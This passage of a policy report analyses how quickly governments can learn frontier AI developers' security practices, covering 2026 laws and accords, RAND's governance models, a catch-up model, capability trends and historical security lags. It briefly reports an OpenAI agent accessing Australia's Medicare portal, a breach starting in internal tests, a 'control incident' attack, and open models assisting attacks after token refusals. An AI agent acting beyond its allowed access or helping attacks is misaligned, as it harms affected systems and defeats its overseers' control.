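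New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act sets a shorter general deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. A short deadline means an earlier warning, but the first report may contain little more than the fact that something went wrong.

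State laws can reveal security practices that companies would otherwise keep private. But a published framework has to be vague about defences, because details would help attackers. State officials also lack federal agencies' intelligence and classified test facilities, so they may receive a report about a foreign attack and be unable to tell whether it belongs to a larger campaign.

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as NDTV Profit's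 *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains.

An auditor may find serious weaknesses, and the company's board may fix them once it hears about them. This could improve security faster than a law that takes years to pass. But a government cannot fine a company for breaking the accord, and officials learn from an audit only what the company or auditor tells them. The European Commission, by contrast, can require companies to answer its questions and punish them for false answers.

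In discussing the executive order of June 2026, the Brennan Center argues that testing and sharing threat information will not be enough now that the administration has weakened the agencies that have to act on the results. An agency that has lost its specialists may be unable to use even an excellent report.

### RAND's four models

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) compares ways of getting developers to adopt stronger security. It examines seven American compliance systems in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems worked less well when they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, reliable checks or real penalties. The report then describes four governance models for AI security.

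| Model | Who would be covered | What a government would learn | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Inspection findings, incident and quarterly risk reports, results of its own attack tests | Congress passes a law and the Commerce Department sets up a new institute |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Outside assessors' audits, scans for flaws and incident reports | The White House budget office changes purchasing rules and FedRAMP adds an AI programme |
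| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Which developers hold a certificate and which have lost it | Companies set up a consortium and agree on standards |
| Supported self-regulation | Developers that choose to cooperate | Whatever companies share, and what agencies find when invited to test defences | Agencies expand existing programmes |

A government would learn most by enforcing security standards, because its staff would inspect sites and attack developers' defences themselves, gaining skill as well as documents. Mitch and colleagues also think this approach offers the best chance of protecting AI models from hostile states, at the highest cost to industry. But it would probably start last. The EU sent its first binding requests to model providers two years after adopting the AI Act in 2024, and the United States would first have to pass a law.

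Authorisation for federal use could start sooner because it needs no new law and builds on the existing FedRAMP programme. It would give officials evidence from outside assessors instead of companies' own descriptions. Its coverage would depend on how much developers want government business, since a company that found the rules too strict could give up that business. Officials would also have to make sure the checks covered research systems. The July breach began in OpenAI's internal tests, so an assessor who looked only at the product sold to agencies could have missed the danger.

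Industry certification could begin as soon as the main developers agreed on it, and those developers would bring the best technical knowledge. A government would learn less, because the consortium would hold the detailed findings, but an agency could still use a public list of certificates to see which suppliers to avoid. Mitch and colleagues expect weaker requirements under this model, since demanding ones might discourage companies from joining.

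Supported self-regulation could start almost immediately. Agencies could share more intelligence, help write standards, vet key staff and test the defences of willing companies. Officials might learn more about a developer's real security from one such test than from a long policy document. But companies with weaknesses to hide would have less reason than others to request a test. The White House accord is closest to this model, but adds an outside auditor.

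A government can combine these approaches. It could offer tests and vetting now, make security a condition of federal contracts within a year or two, and use what its staff learn to write a better law. Starting early matters because protection against the most capable states takes years to build. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but SL5 would take at least five years and need government support. If officials waited for a complete law before starting to learn, much of that time would pass before they could judge whether a developer was on course.

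## What sets the speed of catching up

A government that starts learning early will still fall further behind if developers advance faster than it learns. Its chance of catching up depends on how far behind it starts and how quickly it adopts what developers already do.

### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. *L* is a government's lag in months, and *v* is the number of months of developers' progress that the government absorbs each month. Developers move ahead by one month every month, so the lag changes by 1 − *v*. A government that starts *L*₀ months behind has this lag after *t* months:

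*L*(*t*) = *L*₀ + (1 − *v*)*t*

The gap closes only if *v* is greater than 1, in which case closing takes *L*₀/(*v* − 1) months. The table shows what happens to a government that starts 18 months behind.

| *v* | Lag after one year | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.4 months | Never |
| 1 | 18 months | Never |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 36 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 months |

Catching up takes a long time even at a good pace, because developers keep making progress. At *v* = 1.5, a government that starts 18 months behind needs 36 months to catch up. In that time it has to absorb 54 months of progress, the original 18 plus the 36 that developers add.

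An agency could estimate its *v* by comparing its practice with a developer's records at two dates. Suppose that in January 2026 it tested models the way the developer had in July 2024, and that by January 2027 it had reached the developer's methods of July 2025. It made 12 months of progress in 12 months, so its *v* was 1 and its lag stayed at 18 months.

If developers' level doubles every *T* months, a government lag of *L* months means developers' level is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the government's. For an 18-month lag, that is about 23 times if *T* is 4 and about 6 times if *T* is 7.

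Published doubling times measure what AI models can do, not how well anyone protects, tests or contains them. A company can double its models' hacking ability without improving its own security as much. The ratios show how much the speed of progress matters, but they do not measure any real agency's shortfall.

The model also treats *v* as constant and practice as advancing along a single line. But a government may learn testing quickly and containment slowly, and it can skip methods that newer ones have replaced.

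### How fast models improve

Researchers often measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, usually the time a skilled person would need. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for cyber tasks. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, though UK AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

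Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that offensive cyber ability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks, the evaluator METR originally estimated a doubling time of 7 months, but a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts it at about 3.5 months for more recent models.

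| Tasks measured | Slower estimate of *T* | Difference for an 18-month lag | Faster estimate of *T* | Difference for an 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (UK AISI) | 8 months | 5-fold | 4.7 months | 14-fold |
| Offensive cyber (Lyptus) | 9.8 months | 4-fold | 5.7 months | 9-fold |
| Software (METR) | 7 months | 6-fold | 3.5 months | 35-fold |

These estimates are uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also well defined and easy to check, unlike much real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models handle much shorter tasks inside companies than the benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's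 chart implied.

UK AISI acknowledged that its cyber results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Still, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

The best evidence from inside a developer comes from METR, which worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it was very unsure of this figure too. Anthropic removed from the published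 report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

If developers' security practice sped up in the same way, the *v* of a government that kept working at its old pace would fall by half, but the fall might be delayed. Suppose a government is 18 months behind with a *v* of 1.5, and developers doubled their pace 12 months ago. The government takes four months to work through the last six months of slower progress, and its lag drops to 16 months. Then it reaches the faster period, its *v* drops to 0.75, and the lag starts to grow, which officials who had watched it shrink might not expect.

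Officials who see only released models may also notice an acceleration too late. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration is clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

### Where a government loses time

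A government cannot start working on a problem until it knows about it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI warned the Australian government 84 days after an OpenAI agent accessed the country's Medicare portal. Once warned, a government usually needs money, people and equipment to build the ability to respond, and somebody has to approve each of these.

Catching up normally starts with a budget. In the United States, a law that authorises spending does not provide the money. Congress has to appropriate it separately, and disputes over other subjects can block both steps. The draft bill that would authorise $100 million for CAISSI also contained a provision to override state AI laws. According to Transformer, most Democrats found that provision too broad, which left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

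Security clearance comes after hiring because investigators need to know whom to check. In June 2026, the White House gave the Office of Personnel Management 60 days to widen the hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists. The order set no deadline for filling a job or clearing a recruit, so it does not guarantee that specialists will start work sooner.

Agencies also have to buy computers and software, and an official has to accept the security risks of running them, a decision known as approval to operate. Approval usually comes after the purchase because reviewers need to examine the actual system, although the agency can prepare much of the paperwork earlier.

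The following example uses invented durations to show which steps can overlap.

| Step | Invented duration | Starts after |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 6 months | – |
| Hiring | 4 months | Budget |
| Security clearance | 6 months | Hiring |
| Purchasing | 5 months | Budget |
| Approval to operate | 4 months | Purchasing |

An agency that took one step at a time would need 25 months. If it bought equipment while it hired and cleared staff, it would need 16 months, six for the budget and ten for the staff. The equipment would be ready a month before the staff, so halving the purchasing time would save nothing. Halving the clearance time would save only one month, because the agency would then be waiting for equipment. Officials therefore have to shorten both purchasing and clearances.

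While new recruits wait for their clearances, they can test public models or build unclassified tools, as long as the agency has a system they may use. They can't work on classified tests until they are cleared.

An agency needs to make rules only when it wants to compel others to act. Rule-making can overlap with the other steps, but it can also take far longer than all of them. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. In February 2026, CISA was still arranging public meetings about the rules needed to carry it out, with the first due on 9 March, according to a notice in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*.

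These delays limit how many practices an agency can adopt each year and how far it can catch up. Suppose an agency takes 12 months to adopt a new security practice and can work on four at once, so it adopts four a year. If developers introduce five a year, *v* is 0.8 and the agency's backlog grows. If the agency cuts the time to eight months, it can adopt six a year, *v* rises to 1.2 and the backlog shrinks. But after clearing the backlog, the agency will still be eight months behind, because each new practice takes that long to adopt. More staff would let it work on more practices at once, but only a shorter process would reduce the eight-month lag.

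### Fast and slow government responses

Governments can move much faster than the slowest examples suggest.

| Response | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's directive on fixing software flaws | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Issued 10 June | 8 days |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Opened 14 July | 42 days |
| US framework for voluntary model testing | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Finished by the 1 August deadline | 60 days |
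| UK AISI's pre-release testing | Founding, November 2023 | Under way by 5 February 2024 | About 3 months |
| US guidance on control incidents | End of the Hugging Face attack, 13 July 2026 | Published 16 October | 95 days |
| EU's first formal questions to model providers | AI Act adopted in 2024 | Sent 24 August 2026 | About 2 years |
| US rules on reporting infrastructure incidents | Law passed in 2022 | Still under consultation in March 2026 | About 4 years, unfinished |
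| Revision of NIST's incident-response guide | Previous version, 2012 | New version, 2025 | 13 years |

The American responses in 2026 look faster than they were, because much of the work came earlier. President Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, so agencies could prepare before the 60 days began. He cancelled the signing ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others objected overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*), which also shows that a few phone calls can stop a policy that officials have already written.

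Finishing a framework is also easier than putting it to use. The White House did not say when companies would start using its secret framework for testing models (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It planned to discuss the framework with companies on 4 August, the day after an official confirmed that it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

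The White House had asked for advice on AI incidents 15 months before the October guidance appeared (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The 95 days between the Hugging Face attack and the guidance were therefore only the last part of the work. CISA (2026) and agencies from five countries had already published advice on adopting agents on 1 May, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October document the first government effort to advise on the risks of agents.

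The October guidance came out quickly because it built on slower work. Its writers took the basic steps of incident response from the 2025 version of NIST's general guide, which had last been revised in 2012, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). Thirteen years between revisions would be far too long for advice on agents.

UK AISI is the best example of a government building expertise quickly. It had a head start when it was set up in November 2023, because it grew out of an earlier government taskforce. By 5 February 2024, according to its own published summaries, it had taken on 23 researchers since October, recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and begun testing models before release. In April, it released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. By 20 May, it had more than 30 technical researchers, had announced an office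 in San Francisco and had published its first technical results.

Britain saved time by relying on voluntary access, which required no new law. It could hire people and start testing while politicians were still debating regulation. But this left UK AISI with no legal right to new models when Washington later asked developers to withhold them.

### The deadline for defenders

Hospitals, banks and public agencies have limited time to prepare before open-weight models, which attackers can run without safeguards, match today's best closed models.

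In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay between closed models and open-weight models that match them on cyber at 4 to 7 months. UK AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and identified the earlier closed models with similar performance. Its internal tests had found a delay of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

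The shorter end of the range comes from tests on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or figuring out how a program works. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

The longer end of the 4-to-7-month range comes from tests on simulated networks. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and not among the best at cyber tasks. The range therefore describes the leading open-weight models better than it describes other strong ones. UK AISI gave the network results less weight because they came from fewer tests.

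Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a narrow task, but it answered after a few more attempts. The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with little money could afford many more attempts with the open models, though a cheap model that gets stuck early may still be useless.

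Open-weight developers offer a rough example of a *v* above 1. UK AISI's estimate of their lag behind closed models fell from 6 to 10 months to 4 to 7 months over about a year. The midpoints, 8 and 5.5 months, give a *v* of roughly 1.2, but the ranges overlap, so the true change may be much smaller. A shorter lag also does not guarantee a smaller difference in ability. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that closed models can complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. If it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means they can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

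UK AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the same lag, an open-weight model would match them between August and November. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released on 16 July, performed well below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 came out three months after the April jump, so a large gap was consistent with the earlier lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model still set a new high for open-weight models and helped with attacks without objection.

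The delay covers only cyber abilities, and UK AISI thought its method slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune the tests to suit them. Not all attackers have to wait for an open-weight model. Some will jailbreak a closed one, and a capable state may steal its weights.

Even seven months is short compared with many government processes. CISA gave civilian agencies 180 days, or about six months, to adopt its new deadlines for fixing flaws. An agency that began a process of that length on the day a dangerous ability appeared could finish just before or just after open-weight models caught up. The 16-month hiring and purchasing plan in the earlier example would be far too slow. Agencies therefore have to start such plans before the ability appears, using forecasts or tests of unreleased models, and accept that some of the preparation will be unnecessary.

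The delay also helps only defenders who can use it to prepare. UK AISI describes it as preparation time for those with access to the best closed models. A hospital without that access can still install updates and limit who can log in, but it cannot use the newest models to find weaknesses in its own systems.

### What could help governments learn faster

AI tools could raise *v* by doing some of the technical work. In July 2026, UK AISI described using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform. A small team could check far more settings this way than by hand, though someone still has to decide which findings matter.

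Developers have the same tools, usually earlier. If AI doubles the speed of both sides, *v* does not change. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff, who mostly use its models as assistants, estimated that the newest one let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

The same limit is likely to be severe in government. If an agency needs 12 months to adopt a practice, and only three involve technical work, tools that double the speed of that work save six weeks. The other nine months are spent waiting for money, contracts and approvals. A minister who wants AI to speed up learning therefore has to shorten those steps as well.

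Copying finished methods may help more. A developer that spends a year trying ten ways to contain an agent may find that two work. An agency that receives a clear description of those two can skip the other eight. This is the main reason a follower can have a *v* above 1 even with fewer people. UK AISI has made copying easier by publishing Inspect and tools for running agents in isolation. In June 2026 it also published parts of the engineering software behind its tests.

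Copying has limits because developers keep some methods secret, and an agency has to adapt those it receives to its own systems. As the agency gets closer to the frontier, fewer finished methods remain to copy. It then has to learn from its own mistakes, and its *v* is likely to fall towards 1.

A crisis can also make a government act faster by changing its priorities. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that change sometimes comes slowly, interrupted by short bursts of lawmaking. He expected another frightening event to start the next burst.

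Short bursts of faster progress may not be enough to catch up. Suppose a government 18 months behind has a *v* of 0.8 for 21 months and then, after a crisis, a *v* of 3 for three months. Its lag grows by 4.2 months before the crisis and shrinks by six months after it, so after two years the government is still 16.2 months behind. If *v* had instead risen permanently to 1.5 at the start, the lag would have fallen to six months.

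Crises also draw attention to whatever has just gone wrong. The Hugging Face attack gave agencies a strong reason to finish their advice on control incidents, but it did little to speed up staff vetting. A government that moves specialists from one urgent problem to another may fall further behind on the first.

### What could slow developers down

Pauses by developers would give governments time, but short ones would do little to shorten a long lag. While developers make no progress, the lag shrinks by *v* months each month. At *v* = 0.8, a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 would reduce an 18-month lag by less than two weeks. Developers would have to stop for 22.5 months for a government to catch up completely.

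How fast governments catch up also depends on what developers pause. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing in 2026 but used the time to improve their security. Governments may therefore have fallen further behind in security practice, even though the pauses gave defenders more time before the next increase in models' abilities. For a hospital, that extra time matters more than how far governments trail developers.

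If only one developer pauses, its competitors can overtake it, and governments then have to catch up with them instead. METR's evidence does not suggest that Anthropic was slowing down by October, although Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to control its pace. METR also saw no major obstacle in computing power, data or methods to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

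Even if every frontier developer paused, defenders would still face a deadline to prepare for abilities that already exist, because open-weight developers could keep working towards the level of the closed models already released. A bank that had five months to prepare for those abilities might still have only five months.

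## How long earlier security gaps took to close

Four cases from the history of computer security have dates precise enough to calculate how long a gap lasted. Governments were ahead of outside researchers in public-key cryptography and, along with one company, in differential cryptanalysis. Companies were ahead of the US government in "zero trust" networks and in paying outsiders to report flaws.

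### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and decrypts the message with a second key that is kept private.

James Ellis of GCHQ set out the idea of public-key encryption in an internal report in January 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks described a practical method on 20 November 1973, according to a bibliography on Safari Books Online. A wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories had inspired Ellis by suggesting that the person receiving a call could hide it from eavesdroppers by adding noise to the line.

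Two American academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea in 1976. They did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In 1977, three researchers at MIT found the method now called RSA. Cocks had already described a variant of it. The academics were therefore six to seven years behind GCHQ on the idea and three to four years behind on the method.

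Academics were catching up with GCHQ quickly. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while the academics took about a year to make the same step, which implies a *v* of roughly 4 in the catch-up model. Publication probably helped, because anyone who read Diffie and Hellman's paper could look for a practical method, while only people with access to Ellis's secret report could build on it.

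GCHQ disclosed its work on 1 December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's report. That month, it began putting online six papers on the subject, written between 1970 and 1987. Schneier (1998) still treated the discovery as a claim by the agency in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. But according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel.

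GCHQ seems to have made little use of its head start. In December 1977, Ellis wrote that the agency was still considering possible applications and that many people worried about impostors. By then, the academics had published the idea and a method.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to find the secret key of a cipher. The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference changes along the way. This works because the key cancels out. If a cipher combines two pieces of text, *a* and *b*, with the same piece of key, *k*, by an operation called XOR (⊕), then:

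(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker can therefore follow the difference without knowing *k*. Some output differences are much more likely than others. In one component of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a certain input difference leads to the same output difference for eight of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two. With enough pairs, the attacker can use such biases to find the key.

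IBM developed DES after a bank asked it to protect cash machines, and the US government made the cipher a national standard in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first knew of the technique, so the agency may have known about it before IBM did.

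Outside researchers worked out differential cryptanalysis in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988. In 1989, Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and soon afterwards Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* developed it into a general attack. The lag was about 16 years, and IBM's explanation came four years later.

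The secret protected DES users, though they didn't know why. Biham and Shamir could break a version with half the rounds in a few minutes on a PC, but breaking the full cipher required about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. Designers who didn't know the secret had no such help. Den Boer and Murphy each attacked versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

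IBM's silence also made people suspect that DES contained a hidden weakness. Coppersmith helped design the cipher and wanted to dispel that suspicion, but Biham and Shamir's results support his account.

### Zero trust networks

Organisations traditionally put a firewall around their internal network and trusted the devices inside it. But an attacker who gets past the firewall can reach internal systems fairly easily, as Ward and Beyer explained in *BeyondCorp* (2014). Under zero trust, an organisation checks every user and device before giving them access, even inside its own offices.

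Google started its BeyondCorp project after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated attack in 2009, according to the website *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. When Ward and Beyer's paper came out in December 2014, Google was still moving its applications to the new system. Even a company that controlled all its own systems had spent about five years on the change without finishing it. A second *BeyondCorp* paper, by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), described the design and deployment in more detail.

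NIST published guidance on zero trust in August 2020. In May 2021, after hackers entered federal agencies through SolarWinds software, President Biden ordered agencies to move to zero trust, according to MeriTalk. In January 2022, the White House budget office's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* gave agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet specific goals.

Officials and auditors have given very different impressions of agencies' progress on zero trust. Just before the deadline, the federal chief information officer put the 24 largest agencies "in the high 90 percent range", according to MeriTalk, but did not define precisely what she was measuring. In November 2026, a CISA official said 90% of those agencies had *begun* to implement zero trust, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). GAO found in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026)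 that, as of August, only five of 22 civilian agencies had plans that fully addressed the guidance it checked.

These figures measure different things, and none shows how many networks would withstand an attack. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) overstates the result in its headline, because GAO assessed plans, not networks. An agency with a poor plan may still have good defences.

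Some of the gaps were basic. In its 2021 draft of the federal zero trust strategy, OMB wanted the government to have a complete inventory of its devices by the 2024 deadline. Almost two years after that deadline, the Department of Health and Human Services had not fully identified its assets in its planning. Progress can also vary within one agency. In March 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* criticised the IRS's work on protecting data.

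The Defense Department has until the end of fiscal year 2027 to reach a target level of zero trust and until 2032 to reach an advanced level, both later deadlines, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities*. The 2032 deadline is almost 18 years after Google's first paper. The work will continue after that. Experts described zero trust as a moving target after a reported breach of the Air Force's cloud platform in December 2026, according to *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026).

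### Paid reports of flaws

In September 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found a way to break the encryption in Netscape's web browser in 25 seconds. Within days, Community ConneXion, an internet provider in Berkeley, offered rewards for exposing flaws in supposedly secure software (sameer, *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws*, 1995).

Netscape launched a bug bounty on 10 October. It offered $1,000 for severe security flaws in the test version of its next browser and merchandise for smaller bugs, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. Netscape decided which flaws were severe.

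The Defense Department ran its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in spring 2016, about 20 and a half years after Netscape's announcement. In September 2020, almost 25 years after the announcement, CISA ordered civilian agencies to publish policies for receiving reports of flaws. The order covered only part of the practice because it did not require agencies to pay for reports.

Other software makers were also slow. The Mozilla Foundation, which started with support from AOL's Netscape division, announced a bug bounty in 2004, about nine years after Netscape did. Comparing the Pentagon only with Netscape, the first company to offer a bounty, therefore exaggerates how far the government trailed the industry as a whole.

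### Knowing and complying

In the company-led cases, officials could learn about the practice long before their agencies adopted it, so the table lists the two delays separately. For the cryptographic cases, it lists the time until outsiders rediscovered the idea and the time until the leader disclosed it.

| Practice | Leader and starting date | Time until followers knew | Time until later steps |
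|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | 6 to 7 years | Almost 28 years to disclosure |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | About 16 years | About 20 years to disclosure |
| Zero trust | Google, December 2014 | At most 5 years 8 months | 7 years 1 month to the federal strategy; more than 11 years 8 months to compliance |
| Paid reports of flaws | Netscape, October 1995 | Days | About 20.5 years to the Pentagon's first bounty |

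The knowledge lag for zero trust is an upper limit, because any official could have read Google's paper in 2014. NIST's guidance is later but clearer evidence that the government understood the approach well enough to explain it to others.

GAO's assessment came 140 months after Google's paper. The government took the first 85 months to give agencies a detailed strategy, and agencies had not finished carrying it out 55 months later. With bug bounties, almost all the delay came before the decision to hold one, because the Pentagon's first lasted only a few weeks.

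It is less clear why the Pentagon waited so long. It may have found it harder than Netscape to invite strangers to attack its systems, because its websites were already in use, while Netscape was testing a product before release. But the speed of the trial suggests officials could have tried it much earlier.

### What made the lags short or long

Secrecy delayed outsiders, but they closed both cryptographic gaps by independent rediscovery, long before any disclosure. Nobody could have predicted when that would happen. Even with the full design of DES available from 1977, researchers who tried hard to break it needed another 13 years to find and publish a method its designers already knew.

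A published method removes much of that uncertainty. Google covered practical matters such as unusual cases, tools for diagnosing denied access and a publicity campaign for staff, according to its *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*. Agencies could skip some of Google's experiments, but they still had to change their own networks.

Breaches and public embarrassment led to quicker decisions than publication did. Netscape announced its bounty about three weeks after Goldberg and Wagner's result. Biden signed his order about five months after the SolarWinds attack became public, whereas Google's papers had by then been available for more than six years.

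Agencies can miss mandated deadlines. Biden's order required multifactor login by November 2021, but only 13 agencies had fully deployed it a year after the order, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. Money can help agencies comply. In OMB's *2024 OFCIO Impact Report* (2024), the Education Department's security chief credited a federal technology fund with achieving in a few years what would have taken a decade. That estimate is hard to check, and the White House was presenting its own record in the report.

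Old equipment slows agencies after they decide to act. The CISA official gave the Federal Aviation Administration's older systems as an example. At the Pentagon, 18 major business systems average 18 years old, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Fraud Risk Training for Pentagon IT Programs*. A system of that age dates from about 2008, before Google began its project. Bounties avoid most of this problem because an agency can invite reports without replacing anything, though it still needs staff to fix the flaws.

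### How far the cases apply to AI

AI security practice changes much faster than the practices in these four cases. Zero trust was still worth adopting in 2026, 12 years after Google's first paper. By contrast, two models solved UK AISI's Zero Energy range in 2026, though the institute had expected none to do so that year. An agency that copied such a test seven years late would gain very little.

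Some AI security measures, such as narrow permissions, network isolation and protected logs, will probably remain useful for AI agents for years. Agencies have to apply them to the same old systems that slowed zero trust, so the federal experience since 2022 is a fairly good warning of how long that could take. Agencies that are only starting to use agents can at least set permissions from the beginning instead of taking away access that staff already rely on.

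Independent rediscovery is also harder in AI. Diffie and Hellman did not need anything from GCHQ, and anyone could read the design of DES. Working out how to contain a frontier agent requires a frontier agent, and few organisations have one. Rival developers are therefore the most likely to rediscover each other's methods, which could close the gap between companies while governments remain behind. Open-weight models let outsiders do some of this work, but months later.

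The cryptographic cases also show that outsiders can badly misjudge a secret lead. Between 1976 and 1997, the public record wrongly suggested that academics had been the first to invent public-key cryptography. The NSA could have a similar lead in testing AI models, although the secrecy of its benchmark is no evidence that it does. Disclosure can be faster now, as in 2026, when American agencies partly disclosed the developers' discoveries in cryptography within months.

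Four chosen cases cannot establish a typical lag. They are well documented partly because they are striking, and a practice that an agency copied within a month would attract little attention. But government discoveries that nobody has disclosed or rediscovered cannot be included, and some of those gaps may be even longer. The cases also involve only Britain and the United States. A fair estimate would need a list of practices selected by a fixed rule before anyone calculated their lags.

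CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) gives a broader count for American cyber policy, tracking 82 recommendations that a national commission began making five years earlier. It judged about 35% of them fully implemented, down from 48% a year before, and another 34% close to it. Governments can therefore lose ground after catching up, as CISA did when staff departures reduced the help it could give other agencies with zero trust. Many of the recommendations are proposals for new policy, not practices that companies already used, so the count does not supply the missing base rate for AI security either.

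## Countries and organisations without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer, and most banks, hospitals and software companies don't build frontier models. Many of these organisations use frontier models, though, and any of them may face attackers who use them too. They have to secure AI systems they did not build, usually without seeing the weights, the training data or the developer's internal tests.

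*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index in which the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models. Other states depend on foreign companies for access to frontier AI and on foreign governments to permit that access.

### Securing a model from the outside

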